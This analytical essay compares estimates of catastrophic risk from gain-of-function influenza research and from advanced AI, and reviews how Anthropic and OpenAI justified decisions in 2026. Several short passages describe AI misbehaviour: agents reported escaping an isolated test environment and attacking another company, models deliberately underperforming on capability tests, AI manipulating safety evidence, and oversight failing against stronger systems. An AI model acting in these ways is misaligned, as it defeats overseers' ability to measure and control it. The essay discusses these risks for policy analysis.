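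Fouchier's arithmetic is correct. His highest estimate is 3 × 10⁻¹² per worker per year. For ten workers, that is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, or one escape that spreads about every 33 billion years. His lowest estimate is one every 400 billion years. He called the risk negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

### Which assumptions produce the gap

Three of the assumptions are round numbers, a 10 and two 100s, which together account for a factor of 100,000. The other five together account for a factor of about 400. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how effective individual safety measures were, and he described his values as conservative.

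In Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*", the two disputed nearly every step. From clinical studies, they calculated that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also thought Fouchier was counting some protection twice, because many workers in the accident records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment. And finding no viral infections does not show that the rate was below one in 2,044 laboratory-years. The usual 95% upper limit is three, which reduces the first factor in the table from 4 to about 1.3. (They made a slip of their own, giving Fouchier's infection rate as one per 700,000 worker-years. That is his figure before he allows for vaccines and drugs; the final one is one per 10 million.)

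The most damaging objection is that one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. Antiviral treatment and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure, and in most laboratory infections investigators never find a direct cause. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff believed dangerous material was harmless or did not know what it contained, so they moved it out of high containment to places where the original laboratory's precautions could not protect anyone.

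Fouchier multiplied his factors as though they were independent. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, and only the factor of 2 for ferret adaptation then reduced its chance of spreading, the overall risk would rise about 1,000-fold, from once in 33 billion years to once in 33 million years.

Part of the gap arose because Fouchier was describing one unusually well-equipped laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby were describing an average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that better containment lowers the risk somewhat and wanted impartial assessors to decide by how much. Neither side was impartial, since Fouchier declared that he worked in the field and received American and European funding for it, and Lipsitch had already argued that safer research should replace these experiments.

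Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably be less dangerous to people. Animal studies could still reveal basic biology, he wrote, if scientists checked the results before applying them to people. But in 2011 he had called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if the results did not apply to people, the research lost much of its value as a warning of pandemics. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains were dangerous to humans, and nobody knew which, the risk would fall by a factor of four, but three in four warnings based on such strains would be false. The experiments could still reveal basic biology, as Fouchier argued, but that does not show that they help anyone prepare for a particular pandemic.

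### What the Gryphon assessment could measure

During the funding pause, NIH commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended how to design it. Gryphon presented its results at the board's January 2016 meeting (NSABB, 2016).

*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes a quantitative assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate misuse, and a separate assessment of benefits. The method varied with the available data. Accidents have been recorded, though poorly, but the chance that someone will steal a virus, or recreate it from a published paper, depends on the intentions and skills of people whom nobody can identify in advance, much as the danger to Azorian depended on decisions in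 Moscow.

Even for accidents, Gryphon measured the change in risk compared with research on natural strains, which avoids some of the unknowns. If a modified virus is ten times as likely to spread after an infection and nothing else changes, the risk is ten times as high whether workers become infected once a century or once in a million years. But a regulator can't tell whether the higher risk is acceptable without knowing the original risk.

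Gryphon could not get that baseline from good records. *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005* found no infections among a small group of possibly exposed workers and called the risk of laboratory-acquired influenza "unknown". Gryphon's report was also difficult for outsiders to check. Klotz (2015) wrote in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that he had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages and limited himself to the chapter on accidents.

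Benefits proved at least as hard to estimate. The relevant benefit is what an experiment adds beyond the best safer use of the same money. Lipsitch and Inglesby stressed this point, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, discusses it at length. Measuring that benefit requires predicting the results of both the risky research and the research it displaces. Appealing to unexpected discoveries doesn't help, because safer research can produce those too.

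Supporters could point to practical uses. CDC experts reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding mutations in bird flu there that the ferret experiments had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether these strains were more dangerous than others, because no one had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain before it caused a pandemic. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked a mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign.

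Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. If each killed 20 million people, research that reduced the death toll by 0.1% would save about 670 lives a year on average. Nobody could show whether the reduction would be 0.1%, 1%, or zero.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of the research, complains that nobody ever weighed the risks against the benefits. He correctly adds in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that NIH commissioned the assessment only after the controversy had begun. Gryphon's accident estimates and its account of benefits had no common unit, so no calculation could show whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The officials who weighed Azorian had the same difficulty.

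### From the funding pause to the 2026 ban

In 2016 the advisory board recommended lifting the pause once the government had a system for overseeing the riskiest experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one in 2017 and ended the pause that December. As *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains, the framework covered enhanced versions of pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in humans. It set no numerical risk threshold. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) wanted the government to publish its reviews before experiments began and to require approval from senior officials.

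A broader policy followed in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

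The replacement appeared on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, if the work could seriously harm society. A new independent body must review work that only might have such an outcome before an agency can fund it. Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to set up this body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest. Work that needs this review remains suspended until the new system is running.

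Under this policy, officials consider what an experiment would produce rather than how often laboratory workers become infected, so they no longer have to choose between Lipsitch's accident rate and Fouchier's. But they still have to judge probabilities. An experiment "has the potential" for a listed outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and does not if they think the outcome is possible but highly unlikely. Experts can disagree about which of these descriptions fits an experiment. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* urged agencies to define objective and transparent criteria.

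Reactions split along the same lines as before. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban and the review of borderline cases. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported experts' fears that the ban would weaken preparation for future outbreaks. NIH is also revising the rules that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), open until 19 October, proposes extending them to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

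### What a regulator can do when experts differ this widely

The higher estimate dominates a regulator's calculation of expected deaths even if the regulator thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose the regulator is 99% sure that Fouchier is right and gives only a 1% chance to the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The expected toll is still about 20 deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier's figure adds at most 0.05, even if a pandemic would kill 1.6 billion people. To bring the expected toll below one death per laboratory-year, the regulator would have to be more than 99.95% sure that Lipsitch and Inglesby were wrong. This is the problem of argument error, and Lipsitch and Inglesby cited Ord and colleagues' work on it in their reply.

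To prevent people from blocking an experiment just by publishing an alarming number, a regulator can ask what supports each assumption and leave a safety measure out of the estimate until someone has evidence of how well it works. Removing Fouchier's three round numbers and keeping his other five assumptions gives a pandemic about once in 330,000 to 4 million years. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of death tolls, the expected toll is between about 5 and 4,800 deaths a year. This overstates the risk at Erasmus MC, since sealed cabinets and quarantine must do some good, but it shows that the laboratory needs to demonstrate how well such measures work.

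Some of the missing evidence could be collected cheaply and safely, without making any new viruses. Regular blood tests of laboratory workers would show how many infections go unnoticed. Lipsitch and Inglesby also asked the CDC to publish accidents by containment level, so that analysts could divide infections by the right number of laboratory-years. Until such data exist, it seems reasonable to fund a risky experiment only if its expected benefit exceeds a threshold the regulator set beforehand and no safer experiment can answer the same question.

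A moratorium gives time to collect this evidence, but its drawbacks depend on how much research it stops. The 2014 pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on influenza and coronaviruses, though it seriously interrupted the work of the scientists running them. It also matters who can end a pause and on what grounds. The influenza researchers ended their own in 2013, after three leading researchers said that the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries". The government lifted the 2014 pause once it had a new review process, although the dispute over the size of the risk remained. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years but does not specify what finding would lift the ban. It also leaves privately funded research to later legislation or regulation, and it cannot stop other governments from funding the work in less experienced laboratories.

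## Attempts to calculate the risk from advanced AI

The biologists who argued about influenza research shared a set of accident records, but there are none for superintelligence, an AI system that would outperform people at everything, because nobody has built one. In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked with Nick Bostrom on the risk from colliders, still urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of such a system before releasing it. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), his own calculation of this kind gave 90%.

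### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark calls this probability the Compton constant, after the threshold Arthur Compton supposedly applied to the Trinity test. He told the newspaper that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it", and that a figure several of them agreed on would create the "political will" for global safety rules. He is not neutral, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in building powerful AI.

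Compton's figure has changed in the retelling. The Guardian gives it as one in three million. Tegmark and three of his students define the constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). That paper gives Compton's figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, 90 times higher than the Guardian's, and calls the story "apocryphal". Pearl Buck's original figure, three in a million, lies between the two.

The paper estimates that oversight would succeed in about 9% to 52% of cases, depending on the method, when the AI is much more capable than its overseer. The lower figure implies a 91% chance of failure, close to Tegmark's 90%, but the higher one implies 48%.

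Tegmark's 90% applies only if someone builds superintelligence and tries to control it in roughly this way. The constant also covers only one instance of oversight, so the paper says researchers need to estimate how often people will run the risk. If each instance fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n instances is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% failure rate would give a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 instances.

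Losing control also would not necessarily cause extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, wrote that "most people could die" if humans lose control. If there were a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance that losing control of it would kill everyone, Tegmark's 90% would imply a 22.5% chance of extinction.

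The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* also begins with Fermi's bets on the end of the world, but it points out that the Trinity test was less reckless than they suggest, because Hans Bethe had calculated that igniting the atmosphere was almost certainly impossible. His calculation concerned the physics of nitrogen, so the answer did not depend on who built the bomb. The comparison with AI is weak here because the chance of losing control of an AI depends on designs that nobody has settled and on what companies and governments will do. Bethe also denied that anyone had calculated a probability of ignition, so Tegmark is asking AI companies for a type of number that the Manhattan Project probably never had.

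A defender of Tegmark can answer that the comparison is about responsibility. In both cases a few people were about to do something that might kill everyone, and the rest of the world could reasonably expect them to check first and show their work. That is a good reason to demand an analysis, but it doesn't make the probability calculable.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most common way to estimate the risk is to survey experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, published its fourth large survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, so the data were more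 than 18 months old when published.

The survey's general question was how likely AI progress was to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in an equally lasting and serious way. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) described as the largest of its kind, the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%.

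Opinion moved less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. People tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds.

The spread of the estimates is more informative than their middle value. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that a layperson can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here "the field can't agree on anything". A reader replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy: reducing the chance by several orders of magnitude. The reader has a point if the only question is whether to take precautions, but the two figures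 can still lead to different decisions about how much to give up for those precautions.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how an earlier edition of the survey framed the question, and reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

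The latest survey results are mixed evidence on how much the wording of questions affects forecasts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2098, and the organisers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can shift a date that much, it could also shift the estimated probability of extinction. But the mean answer across all three versions of the extinction question was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone, so small changes in wording had little effect on that average.

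AI Impacts probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because it drew names from venues where those companies publish less than they used to. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. Someone can believe in a 10% risk and still worry more about something else, but the contrast shows that answers depend heavily on whether a survey raises the subject.

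These polls may also influence later estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70% in 2023. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had written, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

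### Forecasting panels and individual estimates

Another approach is to ask people who have been good at predicting other things. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term geopolitical questions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. The AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12% and of extinction at 3%, while the superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%.

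The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Superforecasters have a track record, but not on the risk from advanced AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. If superforecasters' low estimates of risk depend partly on expecting slow progress, those estimates should rise. The comparison doesn't show by how much, because someone can be wrong about how fast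 AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

The institute's newer panel partly separates these two questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, and tied many of the questions to specific scenarios of AI progress. But asking more people will not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that disagreement between experts explained only about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

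A third panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who considered 24 types of risk. For 18 of these, they put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. The study counted a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths as catastrophic, a threshold far below extinction. The 18 estimates are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but if they were different aspects of the same few events, it could be as low as 10%.

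In September 2026, individuals' estimates of the risk became front-page news after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares his estimate with higher ones by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

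| Who | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No time limit | Median 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Delphi panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | Five years, on current trends | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
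| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | No period given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Tegmark | Loss of control | If someone builds superintelligence | 90% |

Newspapers often print such figures side by side as if they were directly comparable. Hubinger's 10% and the AI experts' 3% are further apart than they look, because his estimate covers ten years and theirs almost eighty. Spread evenly over time, his is about 1% a year and theirs about 0.04%.

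Williams's condition also matters when people use forecasts to argue about policy. Another of Hanania's readers noted that some optimistic forecasts probably assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their low risk estimates don't support leaving AI unregulated.

### Multiplying along a chain of events

A risk model breaks the path to disaster into steps and estimates each one, as a probabilistic risk assessment does for a machine. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, published a small example in one member's comments. The forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrived, the chance that AI would cause a million deaths was 70%, counting wars fought with AI, and if it did not, 20%. The total is

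0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 40%.

The calculation lets someone who rejects the 40% figure say whether they think the arrival date is too early or the consequences too grim. It also shows that nearly a third of the risk does not depend on superintelligence.

But the answer depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If all three should be half as large, the total falls from 40% to 15%. Samotsvety's six forecasters gave estimates from 1% to 40%. The group combined them into 9.7%, which matches the average of their odds on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average is 17.3%. As with the project in the worked case, the method of averaging can matter as much as the forecasts.

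Errors grow with the number of steps in a calculation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by multiplying several probabilities, such as the probability that the systems would act as agents. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, his estimate was more than 10%, while reviewers who used the same model got different results. The following table shows how easily results can differ in a chain of six steps that all have the same probability.

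| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% |

If one reviewer chooses 60% for every step and another chooses 80%, their conclusions differ by a factor of more than five, even though they seem to disagree only slightly about each step. A reviewer's errors at different steps are probably related, because a person who is pessimistic about one step is likely to be pessimistic about the others, so the errors cancel out less than unrelated errors would.

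Chains can also produce estimates that are consistently too low. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Someone who forgets this will usually underestimate the risk, because later safeguards are more likely to fail if AI has already evaded its overseers. The model also leaves out any route to disaster that its builder did not think of. A proper assessment of the Shuttle in 1986 would have missed most of the true risk for the same reason.

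Many analysts therefore describe the chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe without assigning numbers to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six types of catastrophe from a hazard through an event to its consequences, in order to find places where someone could intervene. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Chin writes that people mostly describe the risk of extinction vaguely, without giving concrete steps from today's systems to a catastrophe. He also warns that in complex systems several minor failures can combine in ways that a simple chain does not capture.

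### Thresholds from aviation and nuclear power

Even a reliable estimate would not settle whether to proceed unless people also agreed on how much risk was acceptable. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says many risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", though it names none of them.

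Other industries use far lower thresholds, but for much smaller accidents. For colliders, Adrian Kent accounted for this difference in size by scaling British rules for nuclear waste up to the world's population, which gave a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The same method works for aviation. Regulators want each kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. For a plane that carries 200 people and flies continuously, this allows about 0.002 expected deaths a year. With 8.3 billion people at risk, the equivalent limit for extinction is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ per year. Since the world accepts this risk from thousands of airliners, one could instead allow for 10,000 of them, which raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

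Hubinger's estimate is about five million times the higher of these aviation limits. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is more than 20,000 times that limit. If governments judged AI as strictly as airliners, it would fail the test whether they believed the optimists or the pessimists.

A supporter of AI development would reply that these thresholds leave out the benefits, and that people might accept much more risk from a technology that could cure diseases. This is a fair objection to applying the limits mechanically, but it requires an estimate of the benefits, which is no easier to make than an estimate of the risk. The limits would also be hard to apply in practice. An airline regulator can test parts and count flights, but nobody could demonstrate that an AI company had met a limit of two in a billion per year, because the chance of argument error in any such demonstration would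 be far larger than the limit.

### Whether AI permits a bounding argument

LA-602 avoided this problem by showing that burning nitrogen would always release energy more slowly than the air lost it. A similar argument for AI would need a law that limits what a system of any design could do, and a minimum capability that any catastrophe would require. If the limit were below the minimum, nobody would need to know the probability of a catastrophe.

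The physical limits on computers are too loose to help calculate the risk from advanced AI. The human brain shows that a small object using little power can have human-level intelligence, and nobody knows how much more intelligence a system would need to be dangerous.

The difficulty of acting in the physical world looks more promising. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus to building a Lego model without instructions. The sequence, temperature and order must all be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. These obstacles would correspond to the energy losses in LA-602. But Xing concludes only that an attempt would more likely fail than succeed, which is a best estimate rather than a bound, and an attempt that usually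 fails may succeed if repeated often enough. His argument also covers only one route to catastrophe, whereas LA-602 covered every way of heating the air.

Containment might provide another kind of ceiling on the risk. A program with no network connection, no tools and nobody to talk to can do very little harm, however clever it is. This is probably the closest thing to a bounding argument that AI allows. It fails if the containment has gaps. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts how OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The argument also stops applying as soon as the developer gives customers a useful version of the system.

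The remaining kind of evidence is that a particular system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and developers get it from capability tests. Passing such a test proves that a system can do something dangerous, but a system that fails might still succeed on another attempt or with different instructions or tools, and a capable system might even fail on purpose. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. LA-602 also ended with a call for more work, but there was a physical reason to expect that work to confirm its answer.

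A run of successful tests, like the Shuttle's run of successful flights, rules out only fairly large risks. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk per trial was below Compton's three in a million would take about a million independent trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests and would provide little evidence about the next model. The physicists could reuse their calculation for later bombs because nitrogen is the same in every explosion, but each generation of AI differs from the last in ways that developers discover partly by building it.

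*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to supply the missing law by measuring how oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system grows. Such a trend could eventually be useful, but it is a pattern in experiments, not a limit set by nature. The paper acknowledges that its settings are simplified and that its models had to be prompted to behave deceptively. There currently seems to be no bounding argument for superintelligence, but that does not show it would be catastrophic, since many safe things also lack a proof of safety.

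### Whether to use the numbers at all

Some critics think that estimates with so little evidence behind them should not guide policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Before 2100, only human extinction could show that the superforecasters' 0.38% was wrong, and nobody would survive to record it. Even people who offer estimates admit the problem. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says "Nobody knows how to estimate it", and adds that 10% seems "not an unreasonable estimate". Axios suggests that inside AI laboratories, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, multiplying it by the world's population gives a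 false impression of precision.

Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to the final number than to the steps leading to it. Todd could score forecasts of AI progress because they were about dates and abilities that people can check. If a risk model's early steps keep turning out wrong, the model deserves less trust, even if nobody can test its last step.

Leonard Savage's theory supports the opposite argument, that anyone who refuses to give a number still acts on one. A company that keeps building more capable systems acts as though the chance of disaster were low enough for the gains to justify it, and a government that stops the company acts as though the chance were too high. Leaving the number out makes either judgment harder to challenge. The argument applies to pessimists too. International Business Times reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research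 Institute, declines to give a percentage, yet the title of his book with Nate Soares says that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies.

Savage's argument shows that a decision implies a limit on the probability, but not that the person deciding knows what the probability is. Companies could reasonably compromise by publishing a range, stating the outcome and period it covers, and explaining what evidence would change it. This would make their judgment public without presenting it as a measurement.

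The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the limited evidence as the policy problem. Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but they may act too late if they wait for proof. On this view, governments should use policy to produce better evidence rather than simply wait for it.

Some of that evidence already exists, but outsiders cannot see it. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the research group METR reported that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying that competitors could have used it. One sceptic said the report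 "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, called for far more concrete evidence. The two disagree about the danger, but the unpublished data might change either one's mind.

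## How AI developers justified proceeding, pausing and withholding in 2026

Nobody could calculate the risk from advanced AI, but the companies building it still had to decide in 2026 which models to train and release. Anthropic and OpenAI published much of their reasoning. In those documents, they considered whether a model had crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, whether it behaved better than the previous model, and what their competitors were doing, but neither company based a decision on a probability of disaster.

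### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in 2023, set out the protections required at each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures.

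Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that commitment. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. It said that if one paused while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

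An appendix to the new policy describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the appendix, a model counts as "highly capable" if, for example, it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
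| Competitors have strong protections | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Strong evidence that the protection is significantly better | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

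Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one competitor has weak protections, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Both promises also depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies have good reason to keep secret. Without that evidence, Anthropic may proceed, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to wait, as it did before the *Challenger* launch.

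In Anthropic's defence, a conditional promise it will keep may be worth more than an absolute one it would break under pressure. The new policy also states the conditions in advance, so outsiders can challenge the company when those conditions seem to apply. That may happen soon, because METR estimated in November that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as before. This is close to the speed in the definition of "highly capable", although the two baselines may differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

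Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update yet to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Many critics saw it as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People may have joined, trusted or defended Anthropic partly because of such assurances.

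### From "very low" to "low" risk

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it updates the analysis, usually in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Company experts draft each Risk Report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The report needs approval from the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, only if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

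Anthropic's system cards rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's policy does not assign numbers to these terms, so the change could mean that the risk had doubled, that it had risen a hundredfold, or only that Anthropic had become less sure of its evidence.

Under the policy, such verdicts rest on a description of how a catastrophe could happen, tests of what the model can do and tends to do, and an assessment of how well the protections work. A developer can at first argue that a model lacks the ability to commit sabotage. As models improve, the developer has to rely more on monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Showing that a capable model will not do something is harder than showing that a weak one cannot, so a verdict could reasonably worsen even if the new model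 behaved better than the old one. Anthropic also warned that AI systems may be able to manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a risk assessment.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement gives the report's conclusion some outside support. But if the method is doubtful, a correct conclusion about one model gives little reason to trust the conclusion about the next.

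Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. These conditions are better than those CERN set in 2008, when most of the physicists who reviewed its collider worked at CERN, though Anthropic still chooses the reviewers.

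### OpenAI pauses training and releases Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets risk thresholds based on what a model can do. It covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the highest level, Critical, if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

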